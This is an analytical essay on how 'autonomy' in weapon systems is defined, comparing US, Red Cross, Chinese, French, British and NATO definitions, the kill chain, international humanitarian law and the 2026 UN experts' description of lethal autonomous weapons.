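# What autonomy means in weapons systems: control, certainty and human judgement

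## Weapons that choose targets, and the words used to describe them

Most people in the field use "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Much of that discussion has been about what "autonomous" means, because people use the word for several properties, and a weapon may have one without the others.

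Two uncrewed aircraft illustrate the difficulty. The armed drones best known to the public fly under remote control, and a person controls every use of their weapons (Scharre and Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2015). The pilot watches a vehicle through the drone's camera and approves a strike on it. The Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), works differently. It is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area carrying a warhead and destroys itself in the attack. IAI advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. In its brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls the drone "fully autonomous" and says it performs every step after launch, from searching for an enemy radar to destroying it.

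People decide when and where to launch the Harpy, and which radar signals count as a target, but nobody approves the strike on a particular radar. Control here means the power of identifiable people to determine, and to change, what a weapon attacks, from its design until impact. Certainty means how precise and well founded the operator's expectation is, at activation, of what the weapon will strike, where, when and with what effect. An operator can have more of one than the other. The drone pilot can call off the strike until the moment of release but may still be wrong about who is in the vehicle. The Harpy operator may be quite sure that the weapon will hit a transmitting radar without knowing which one or exactly when, and cannot call the weapon back.

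### The steps of an attack

Militaries call the sequence of an attack a kill chain. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power research body, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Chief of Staff of the US Air Force. He predicted that it would become possible to find, fix, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", for the attack and the check on its results.

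| Step | What it involves | Remotely piloted drone | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting something that may be a target | Crew and analysts, using the drone's sensors | The weapon, using its radar seeker |
| Fix | Establishing where it is, and often what it is | Crew and analysts | The weapon |
| Track | Keeping hold of it until the attack | Crew, with help from software | The weapon |
| Target | Settling on this object for attack, and on the means | People | People set the kind of target and the area before launch; the weapon picks the individual radar |
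| Engage | Applying force | The pilot releases a missile, which steers to the target | The weapon flies into the radar |
| Assess | Checking the result | Crew, using the drone's sensors | People, by other means, since the weapon no longer exists |

People and machines can divide the work in other ways, many of them old. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume from NATO's transformation command, Scharre gives the example of a fighter pilot attacking an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Software helps to sense and identify the aircraft, the pilot decides to attack, and the missile homes in by itself. Ship-defence guns automate more of the process. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) describes systems such as the Dutch Goalkeeper, whose radar detects an incoming missile and whose computer then aims and fires. The machine carries out every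 step from "find" to "engage", but people have placed it on a particular ship to shoot at a narrow class of objects.

Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine that tracks a target already identified by a person raises much less concern than a machine that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. That seems right, because the later steps rely on the early identification. Someone who approves a strike at the "target" step may simply be approving what software concluded at "find". In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy recorded that positive identification belongs to "fix", three steps before "engage", in dynamic targeting, the process for targets that forces take on during an operation. So the claim that "a human makes the decision" doesn't specify which step the human takes or whose information they rely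 on.

### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

In philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself. For Kant, this means having a will that acts on its own principles, and we can ask such a being for its reasons and hold it to account. Engineers use the word in a much weaker sense, which Lundgren and Wood, following the scholar Heather Roff, define as only the ability to act without someone or something directing the action at that moment. The Harpy has this machine autonomy for most of its flight. It has no moral autonomy, since it did not choose to attack radars, cannot reconsider the attack, and cannot be held responsible for the result.

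Some researchers find the shared word "autonomy" so misleading that they would rather drop it. Boulanin cites Stensson and Jansson, who argue that it implies philosophical qualities that technology cannot have. Lundgren and Wood keep the word but hold that machines only ever "execute processes" and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. They assume this more than they argue for it, and elsewhere in the same draft they qualify it with "so far". Their claim is hard to dispute for the weapons discussed here.

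If the machine cannot answer for an attack, people must, and it matters which people. Scharre observes in the NATO volume that when a weapon selects its own targets, the decision about specific targets shifts from the soldier on the battlefield to the engineers, testers and evaluators who built the target specifications into the weapon. On this account, people still make the decision behind a Harpy attack, but they make it earlier and in general terms, and some of them will never see the radar it attacks. Much of the dispute about control is about whether a decision that early and that general is enough.

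### Scharre's three dimensions

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, separates machine autonomy into three dimensions in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision or task it performs. He regards these dimensions as independent, so a weapon can rank high on one and low on another. He therefore thinks it is meaningless to treat "full autonomy" as a point that technology might one day reach.

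The loop terms describe the relationship between human and machine. With a human *in* the loop, as with a remotely piloted drone, the machine performs a function and then waits for human input before it continues; in an attack, someone must approve each strike. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can continue on its own while a person watches and can step in. With the human *out* of the loop, as with the fire-and-forget Harpy, nobody can intervene once the machine is active. Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries with defensive systems, deployed or in development, that have a supervised, on-the-loop mode. These systems are meant to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one.

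These terms often describe a way of using a weapon rather than a fixed type of weapon. IAI markets a related munition, the Mini Harpy, as "Fully Autonomous & MITL", where MITL stands for "man in the loop". Janes, the defence publisher, quotes the company's statement that the design gives operators control up to the last moment, including the power to stop an attack at any stage. If so, the same munition can have a person approving its attack on one mission and nobody able to stop it on another. The person's role can also change in flight, since a supervisor whose radio link fails is out of the loop. The terms describe only whether a person can act, not whether that person has enough knowledge or time to act well.

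People distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous machines by their complexity. In the usage Scharre reports, an automatic machine, such as a tripwire, a mine or a toaster, responds to its surroundings in a simple, mechanical way. An automated machine, such as a programmable thermostat, follows more elaborate rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could have predicted directly from their code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk. Scharre adds that there are no clear boundaries between these levels.

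Andrew Williams, Scharre's co-editor, does propose a distinction in *Autonomous Systems*. He suggests that an automatic system uses fixed rules to turn a restricted set of inputs into determinate outputs, whereas an autonomous one will not always give the same output for the same input. Boulanin's technical account reveals a problem with this test. The simplest controllers it describes apply if-then rules, such as detonating a mine if the weight on it lies between two values. More complex ones hold a model of the world and compare the consequences of possible actions, as the Meteor air-to-air missile does when it works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. Designers can put a random choice into either sort. Boulanin's example is a vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle. By Williams's test, the vacuum cleaner is autonomous and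 a missile that always computes the same route from the same data is not, which is nearly the opposite of what people want the words to mean.

There is also no agreement on the terms. Lundgren and Wood quote the International Committee of the Red Cross, which stated in 2019 that there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, and they treat autonomy as a sliding scale. Manufacturers choose their words freely, so readers learn very little about what a weapon does from whether it is called automatic or autonomous. In the brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI claims "automatic search and engagement" for the same munition that it elsewhere calls fully autonomous.

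Williams concedes that the difference between automatic and autonomous hardly matters for judging human control. It matters more for certainty, since a machine that learns or chooses at random is harder to predict, but complexity is still a poor guide to how certain an attack's outcome is. A landmine responds to pressure about as predictably as any machine can, yet the soldier who lays it has little idea who will step on it, or when. Much of the uncertainty about an attack comes from where the weapon operates, and a simpler mechanism does not remove it.

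The mine also illustrates the third dimension, the task. Scharre compares it with a toaster, which also uses simple mechanical switches and has humans out of the loop once activated. The difference is in the task, since the mine kills people and the toaster only browns bread. He concludes that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until we specify the function. An "autonomous" car, for example, drives itself, but a passenger chooses the destination. Boulanin takes the same functional approach, arguing that a weapon that navigates by itself raises few of the legal and ethical problems of one that selects and attacks targets by itself. People in the debate often call selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions".

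Asking about functions also avoids confusion over the word "system". Williams notes that the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, has nobody on board but depends on an operator and a large ground crew, so the aircraft is unmanned but the system is manned. If "system" always includes the people who command and support a weapon, no military system is ever fully autonomous, which is little help to someone who needs to know whether a person will approve the next strike.

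Scharre is right that the dimensions are conceptually independent, since a machine's complexity does not determine how closely a person supervises it. In practice they tend to change together, because designers often add complexity so that a machine can take over a harder task. A pressure switch is enough for a mine, but a weapon that has to tell a tank from a tractor needs something more complex. A change in one dimension is therefore a reason to check the others, though it doesn't prove that they have changed.

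### The legal duties in an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on states and on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever machine they use. The main rules relevant here are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target beforehand and calling off the attack if it proves unlawful.

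None of these rules mentions autonomy, and Scharre finds no prohibition on autonomous weapons as such in the NATO volume. He says a weapon's lawfulness depends on the setting. A weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians would be unlawful wherever its users should expect to need that ability, but could be lawful elsewhere. The person who launches a Harpy therefore has to judge the search area as well as the weapon.

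Article 36 of the Protocol also imposes a duty long before any attack. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field could not pass this review, because the weapon soldiers used would differ from the one that was tested. They also argue that including self-modification in the definition of an autonomous weapon therefore makes all such weapons illegal before the debate about them begins.

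## Choosing a definition of an autonomous weapon

Self-modification is only one of the properties that governments and scholars use to define an autonomous weapon. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions that states and international organisations had put forward by 2020. They differ on whether a weapon is autonomous because it needs no further human action, has advanced abilities, cannot be stopped, or learns in use. The choice of definition determines which weapons a rule covers and whether the word "autonomous" already implies less control or less certainty, or leaves both questions open.

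### Weapons that need no further human action

Lundgren and Wood take the US Defense Department's definition as the model of what they call the standard view. It comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. The revision changed "a human operator" to "an operator", with no obvious effect on which weapons count.

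The directive may have been revised again since 2023, so the 2023 wording is worth checking against the current version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 wording in November.

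The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar but more detailed definition. In its 2016 version, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, an autonomous weapon is any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The detail is useful because, as Heather Roff has complained, the US definition leaves it unclear whether "select" includes detection.

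Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes an attack that illustrates the ambiguity, a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation found that human operators directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software then picked a specific target, probably the propane tanks. People selected the target if that means choosing the station, but if it means choosing the tanks, the drone did, which makes it an autonomous weapon under both the US and the Red Cross definitions.

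Both definitions describe what a machine can do without further input, and neither implies that people are unable to intervene. The Mini Harpy would count as autonomous even on a mission where an operator approves the attack. Nor do the definitions require the operator to be less certain of what the weapon will do, though this is often so in practice. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator's uncertainty depends on the weapon and the setting. For example, the crew of a ship-defence gun can expect it to fire at little other than fast objects approaching the ship.

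Some governments have started from the same idea and added conditions that do reduce control. In 2017 the Netherlands described a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack. In 2020 Germany reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for weapons that completely exclude people from decisions about their use. Norway in 2017 instead excluded highly automatic weapons already in service that operate within tight limits of space and time. Operators know what such weapons will hit largely because of those limits, so Norway in effect kept the term for weapons whose operators are less certain.

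### Weapons with advanced abilities

The UK used a much more demanding definition. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which Lundgren and Wood date to 2017 and Taddeo and Blanchard to 2018, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action from several alternatives. According to the doctrine, an autonomous unmanned aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, though its individual actions might not be, and humans might still oversee it. The definition therefore included some loss of certainty but no loss of control. Similarly, an officer who gives a capable subordinate an objective knows roughly what the subordinate will try to achieve but not each step, and can still countermand the order.

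No weapon met this description. *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov* (Koniar, 2024), a Slovak philosopher's review of the debate, adds that nobody can test whether a weapon really "understands" what its commander wants. New doctrine replaced the British definition in 2022. Lundgren and Wood consider the newer version less strict but still narrower than the standard view.

NATO's glossary also treats unpredictability as a mark of autonomy. It distinguishes an automated system, which follows set rules to a predictable outcome, from an autonomous one, which pursues its goals by a "potentially unpredictable course of action". The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further in his 2016 definition, as Koniar reports. It covers a weapon that chooses its targets without human oversight and is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works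 perfectly. The last condition is helpful because it separates uncertainty that comes from a weapon's design from uncertainty caused by faults. For example, a remotely piloted drone with a bad motor is unreliable, but that doesn't make it autonomous.

### Weapons that nobody can stop, or that learn in use

China's 2018 paper to the UN talks, as Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It is lethal. People neither intervene nor exercise control at any point during its task. Nobody can terminate it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. It also "evolves", meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five, so the definition requires both less control and less certainty.

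The diplomats' condition about indiscriminate effect is peculiar because a weapon that kills regardless of the target already violates the rule of distinction. A ban on such weapons would therefore add little to existing law. The condition is also hard to reconcile with a definition that the Chinese military used in 2011, which described a weapon that uses AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy" enemy targets automatically. Koniar finds much the same elements in a Chinese paper from 2022 as in the one from 2018.

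Like China's, France's 2016 definition combines a loss of human control with a loss of predictability. It required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. France expected that such a weapon would most likely need to learn, since nobody could program it in advance for every situation in a war, and concluded that it would be unpredictable. France also stated in the definition that these weapons did not yet exist.

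| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Less control by definition? | Less certainty by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (2023), Red Cross (2016) | It can select and attack targets without further human action | No | No |
| Netherlands (2017) | It does so, and nobody can stop the attack | Yes | No |
| Germany (2020) | People have no part in decisions about its employment | Yes | No |
| UK (until 2022) | It understands intent and chooses its own course | No | Partly, for individual actions |
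| NATO (2020) | It decides and acts on acquired knowledge to reach its goals | No | Partly ("potentially unpredictable") |
| Sparrow (2016) | It chooses targets without oversight and is too complex to foresee fully | Yes | Yes |
| France (2016) | It has no link to the chain of command and probably learns | Yes | Yes, as an expected result of learning |
| China (2018) | It has all five characteristics, including learning and no means of termination | Yes | Yes |

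### Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition

Taddeo and Blanchard found four characteristics that recur in the official definitions: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. Only France and China mentioned learning. They consider its absence from the other definitions a serious omission, because militaries increasingly replace fixed rules with machine learning. They also object that France equated autonomy with a lack of control, arguing that "automation makes human intervention unnecessary but does not make human control impossible". For example, a crew can let a defensive gun fire by itself and still be ready to switch it off.

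They then propose a definition that they intend to be value-neutral. An autonomous weapon is an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in changing surroundings, without the direct intervention of another agent. An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment. If s is the state, x is what the sensors report and f is the rule that produces the next state, then

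s(next) = f(s, x).

In a ship-defence gun, s might include the computer's estimate of an incoming missile's position and speed. Each radar return changes the estimate, but f, the rule for updating it, stays the same. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude the landmine at this point as merely automatic, because it reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal.

The agent "may also" be able to change its transition rules, that is, f itself. A gun that revised its method of aiming after each miss would be doing this. The word "may" makes learning optional, and Taddeo and Blanchard state that machines with fixed rules and machines that learn can both be autonomous.

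The definition also requires that someone deploy the agent to exert kinetic force against an object or a person, and that the agent be able to "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention. The "or" is a problem because, read literally, it includes a remotely piloted drone whose software identifies vehicles for the pilot, and a missile that homes in on a target the pilot chose. Taddeo and Blanchard probably meant "and", since their commentary describes a weapon that both selects and attacks by itself. They add that people can be in, on or out of the loop once the weapon is deployed, so the amount of control depends on how people use it. Lethal autonomous weapons are the subset meant to exert force against human beings.

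Like the US definition, this one does not make less control or less certainty part of what autonomy means. The main difference is the requirement about internal states, which excludes the landmine, but this distinction is less clear than it looks. A mine that counts passing vehicles and explodes under the third has an internal state, the count, and changes it without anyone's help. It is hard to say in what sense this mine pursues a goal and an ordinary one doesn't.

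### Objections to the standard view

Lundgren and Wood think a good definition depends on what people need it for. A geneticist may want to define a yellow Labrador by its taxonomy and the genes for its coat, while for other purposes "a dog that retrieves hunted birds" is enough. For weapons, where regulators, soldiers and scholars all use the same terms, Lundgren and Wood put usefulness ahead of finding the one true description. They want a starting definition to be accurate, useful and acceptable to non-scientists. It should also be neutral, meaning that it should not settle later debates in advance, depend on whether the weapons exist yet, or tie them to one use. The French definition clearly fails the test about existence. Lundgren and Wood make a similar complaint about the former British definition, which they think the UK designed so that it could disown such weapons.

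Lundgren and Wood fault the standard view for covering far too much. It doesn't mention machines, so in principle it could cover combat dogs, the bats that American researchers hoped to load with incendiaries in the Second World War, and even soldiers. It includes landmines and missile interceptors alongside the most advanced AI. It might also include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda, since the chatbot "selects" people and "engages" them. Lundgren and Wood also find the view too narrow in one respect. It covers weapons that "can" select and engage targets, and they worry that a rule with this wording would stop applying to a weapon while it was temporarily broken.

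The points about dogs and broken weapons are minor and easy to fix. People are unlikely to read the US directive as a policy on soldiers, and a sensible reader would take "can" to describe a type of weapon rather than one unit's condition on a particular day. The chatbot counts as an autonomous weapon only if "engage" is read loosely. The Red Cross definition avoids most of this difficulty by listing what an attack involves, such as using force against a target or destroying it.

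Koniar divides definitions into those based on the relationship between human and machine and those based on the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and he concludes that neither can serve as a basis for regulation. A definition based on the human–machine relationship is broad enough to include Patriot, Iron Dome, Brimstone, the Harpy and the Phalanx, a close-in defence system that can select and attack targets by itself in one of its four modes. Koniar cites Michael Horowitz, who later presented the 2023 directive for the Pentagon, for the view that armed forces are very unlikely to give up effective weapons that they have used for years without serious controversy. Horowitz also warned that a ban based on such a broad definition could remove precision munitions that reduce civilian deaths.

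Definitions based on sophistication exclude those weapons, but they require a boundary between automated and autonomous machines that nobody has drawn convincingly. Koniar repeats Scharre's remark that people call a new machine autonomous until they understand it, then call it merely automated. Koniar thinks combining the two approaches in one definition doesn't help much either, because the definition would still need that boundary. He recommends that the debate move from defining these weapons to describing their characteristics.

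Koniar has a good argument against basing a ban on the standard definition. The argument is weaker against using the definition for duties such as testing and review, because a navy could carry those out while keeping its guns.

### Objections to the demanding view

Lundgren and Wood call definitions with extra conditions "demanding", and they treat Taddeo and Blanchard's as the best-developed example. Their best objection is to the condition that a system is an autonomous weapon only when someone deploys it to exert force. Under that condition, a missile-armed drone stops being an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight and may become one again in mid-air when its commanders change its orders. A self-driving car becomes one if an insurgent uses it to ram the gates of a base. A regulator would have to learn the purpose of each mission before knowing which rules applied. Lundgren and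 Wood also point out that requiring "kinetic force against a physical entity" excludes autonomous weapons that jam navigation signals or attack computer networks, both of which are now central to warfare.

Lundgren and Wood's objection to the phrase "artificial agent" is less convincing. They argue that it is too broad, because a human clone would be an artificial agent, and too narrow, because a true agent can take responsibility for its choices and no machine can. But Taddeo and Blanchard take the term from computer science and explain the technical sense they intend. Lundgren and Wood themselves separate machine autonomy from moral autonomy, and the same distinction answers their objection about agency.

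The dispute with the greatest consequences is about self-modification. Besides the argument that a self-modifying weapon could not pass an Article 36 review, Lundgren and Wood cite Article 51 of the same Protocol. It prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. They think a weapon able to alter its own internal states and programming would be too unpredictable to satisfy either rule, which gives them a second reason to say that a definition based on self-modification prejudges the legal debate.

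This argument conflates a machine's ability to change its state with its ability to change the rule f that governs those changes. Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish the two in their definition and require only the first. A machine with a fixed rule and a known starting state responds the same way every time it receives the same sequence of inputs, however many states it passes through. A traffic light, for example, changes state all day and is predictable. Someone testing a ship-defence gun can establish what it does with a given set of radar returns, but not which returns it will receive in battle. That uncertainty, as with the landmine, comes from the surroundings.

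Some machines that change state are unpredictable. A designer may include a random choice, or the machine may have so many possible states that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, which makes it predictable in principle but not in practice. Randomness or complexity causes the unpredictability in these cases, so changing state does not by itself make a weapon unpredictable.

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is neutral about learning as worded, but their commentary on it is partly to blame for the confusion. Their example of an internal state is the configuration of a neural network, including its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If a change in the weights counts as a change of state, learning can satisfy the part of the definition that was supposed to be independent of learning. They also describe the ability to adapt as one of four essential factors, and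 in one passage they write as though their definition required that a weapon can change its transition rules.

Even a weapon that learns in use is not as clearly illegal as Lundgren and Wood suggest, because much depends on what it learns. A drone that gets better at flying in strong wind, but has a fixed list of targets, changes only within limits that a reviewer could set and test. A drone that revises its own criteria for recognising a tank is far harder to review, since the change affects what it attacks. Lundgren and Wood are right that a definition requiring that kind of learning makes it almost automatic to find such weapons illegal, so anyone discussing whether autonomous weapons can be lawful should use a different one.

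### A base definition with added modules

Lundgren and Wood keep the standard view as a foundation and build on it. Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and the condition about proper functioning means that a broken weapon still counts. They acknowledge that this definition is nearly as broad as the US wording, and regard it as suitable only for the most basic rules.

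For anything more specific, the user adds modules. Lundgren and Wood consider four of them central:

- the level of autonomy, including whether the weapon can learn or rewrite its programming
- the steps of the kill chain that it performs by itself
- whether its designers intended it to be lethal
- whether it targets people or objects

Six narrower modules cover mobility and defensive use, swarming, kinetic or explosive effects, electronic warfare, cyber operations and information operations. A navy writing rules for its ship-defence guns might define them as machine-based anti-materiel weapons that find, track and engage incoming missiles without human input at the time. A diplomat drafting a prohibition might instead specify anti-personnel weapons that can change their own target criteria while in use.

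The modules can also change what counts as the weapon. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. Such software fits the base definition poorly because it does not itself strike anything. However, Lundgren and Wood's module for kill-chain steps replaces "identify, select, and engage" with whichever functions the user lists, so a rule could cover targeting software directly.

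This scheme is useful because drafters have to state each condition separately, so everyone else can see which condition excludes which weapon. But Lundgren and Wood write of "autonomy of level n" without choosing a scale for n. They also offer no separate module for whether an operator can stop the weapon, or for how large an area it searches and for how long. Anyone interested in control and certainty would have to add these, which Lundgren and Wood allow by describing their list as incomplete. The scheme doesn't settle political disagreements either, since two governments that cannot agree on a definition may find it just as hard to agree on the modules. Lundgren and Wood give good advice when they ask the parties to draft definitions together and be honest about their political aims, but governments have an obvious motive to ignore it.

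### Three weapons under three definitions

Three examples show the practical effect of these choices. The first is a simple anti-personnel mine with a pressure switch, buried by a soldier. The second is a warship's missile-defence gun in automatic mode, which the crew can switch off. The third is an imaginary drone that searches for armoured vehicles and adjusts its own recognition software as it flies. Its operator can recall it.

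| Weapon | US directive (2023) | Taddeo and Blanchard | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Autonomous on Lundgren and Wood's reading, though it is arguable whether a mine "selects" anyone | Not autonomous, because it only reacts to a trigger | Not autonomous, because it doesn't learn |
| Missile-defence gun | Autonomous, in the operator-supervised category | Autonomous, because it changes state in pursuit of a goal | Not autonomous, because the crew can stop it and it doesn't learn |
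| Self-learning drone | Autonomous | Autonomous, with the optional ability to change its rules | Not autonomous, because the operator can recall it |

China's definition excludes all three weapons. The mine comes closest to meeting it, because it is lethal, works without human intervention, cannot be stopped from a distance and explodes under anyone, but it cannot learn. The drone can learn, but its recall signal is enough to exclude it. Even without the signal, the definition might still exclude the drone, because a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles does not kill regardless of its target. The UK's former definition would also have excluded all three, since none of them can understand a commander's intent.

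The US directive and Taddeo and Blanchard's definition classify the mine differently, but under both, the gun and the drone are autonomous weapons. These two weapons are very different to operate. The gun's crew knows what kind of object it will fire at and roughly where, while the drone's operator cannot be sure that the drone will recognise targets at the end of the flight as it did at the start. A user who was told only that both were "autonomous weapons" would not learn of this difference.

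### Matching the definition to the rule

A broad definition suits general duties, such as requirements to test weapons, train operators and review designs before use. When the Pentagon revised the US directive, Horowitz told journalists that it lays out requirements of this kind and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a developer can't escape the whole policy just by arguing that a weapon falls short of full autonomy. Including too much is safer here than including too little, because an unnecessary review of a familiar gun takes some time and money, while a gap in the definition could let an untested weapon reach the battlefield.

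A ban, by contrast, can fail because its definition is too broad. A state that signed such a ban would lose its missile defences, so most states that have them would refuse to sign. A ban therefore needs narrower conditions that cover only what people object to. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on the rest. This partly answers Koniar, because the broad definition covers all autonomous weapons while the prohibition applies only to some of them. The parties would still have to agree on what "meaningfully" means. UN experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons in 2026, but the treaty's review conference that November extended the talks by two years without opening negotiations on binding rules.

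A narrow definition also gives a state a way to exempt its own weapons. The UK declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, when its definition described machines that nobody knew how to build. Article 36, a British campaign group, observed that such statements could "appear progressive" without constraining the development of weapons with ever greater autonomy. China has expressed support for banning the use of lethal autonomous weapons but, as Taddeo and Blanchard point out, its definition is so narrow that the ban would not address weapons with less autonomy. Each condition in a definition adds a possible way to exempt a weapon. Under the Chinese or the Dutch wording, a manufacturer can do so by fitting an off switch, even if nobody would have time to use it.

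States can achieve the same thing without changing the definition, by limiting who must follow the rule, so a rule's scope deserves as much attention as its terms. For example, Human Rights Watch points out that the US directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

A government may propose a narrow definition in good faith, because it wants to prohibit the worst weapons before anyone builds them. One way to judge its motive is to apply the definition to the weapons it already owns or is developing. If none of them counts, the next question is which condition excludes them and whether that condition is related to the harm the rule is supposed to prevent.

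## The description of autonomous weapons agreed by UN experts in 2026

In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a common description of these weapons. The governments involved had very different aims, and any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked the result because the group decides by consensus. The group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could draft material for a treaty but not negotiate one. The report it adopted is not binding.

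Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described its work to a preparatory committee the following week, as the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. Delegations had met formally for 30 days over three years. From the second session of 2024 they worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair kept revising. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six drafts and sets of suggestions from December 2025 to 3 September 2026, one of them on the description alone. The chair had proposed that delegations "stop the clock", and the official date of adoption is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

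The description is in paragraph 25. A few hours before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had agreed to it, and an automatic UN transcript records his remarks. His explanation matters because several phrases had changed since the previous winter, and small changes in wording can include or exclude whole classes of weapon.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, described a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could identify, select and engage a target without a "human operator" intervening "in the execution of these tasks". InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the adopted text, quotes in translation a similar description of one or more weapons that can identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention.

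The chair said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, and that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. As under the US definition, a Mini Harpy therefore counts even when an operator approves the strike, and a ship-defence gun counts even while its crew fires it by hand. This avoids the problem Lundgren and Wood found with definitions that depend on the mission. It is less clear whether a remotely piloted drone counts if it needs only a software update to attack by itself. A government could reasonably say that the drone isn't capable of doing so until someone installs the update.

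The group removed the word **"identify"** in May 2025 and restored it in December. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) why he would have left it out. If a weapon has to perform all three functions by itself, a state might claim that people did the identifying because they loaded the target profile before launch. The crew of a Harpy does this when it supplies a library of radar signatures. Connecting the verbs with "or" would solve that problem, but the description would then also cover a missile that only homes in on a target chosen by its pilot, since that missile "engages" by itself.

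Sari proposes using only "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. His longer paper, *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), argues that the division of labour between operator and system matters more than the words joining the functions. The group kept "identify", but the chair addressed much of the concern by explaining that a weapon still fits the description if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects within that class to identify, select and engage.

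The phrase "functionally integrated" covers parts that work as one system without being in one casing. A radar on a hill, a computer in a vehicle and a drone overhead could together find and attack a target. The word "functionally" makes it hard to argue that there is no autonomous weapon because no single part does the whole job. The description does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides whether to order a strike. According to the Lieber Institute article, by June 2026 the phrase described the technological components instead of the whole combination. The difference is slight, though the December wording makes it clearer that the weapon and its software have to work together.

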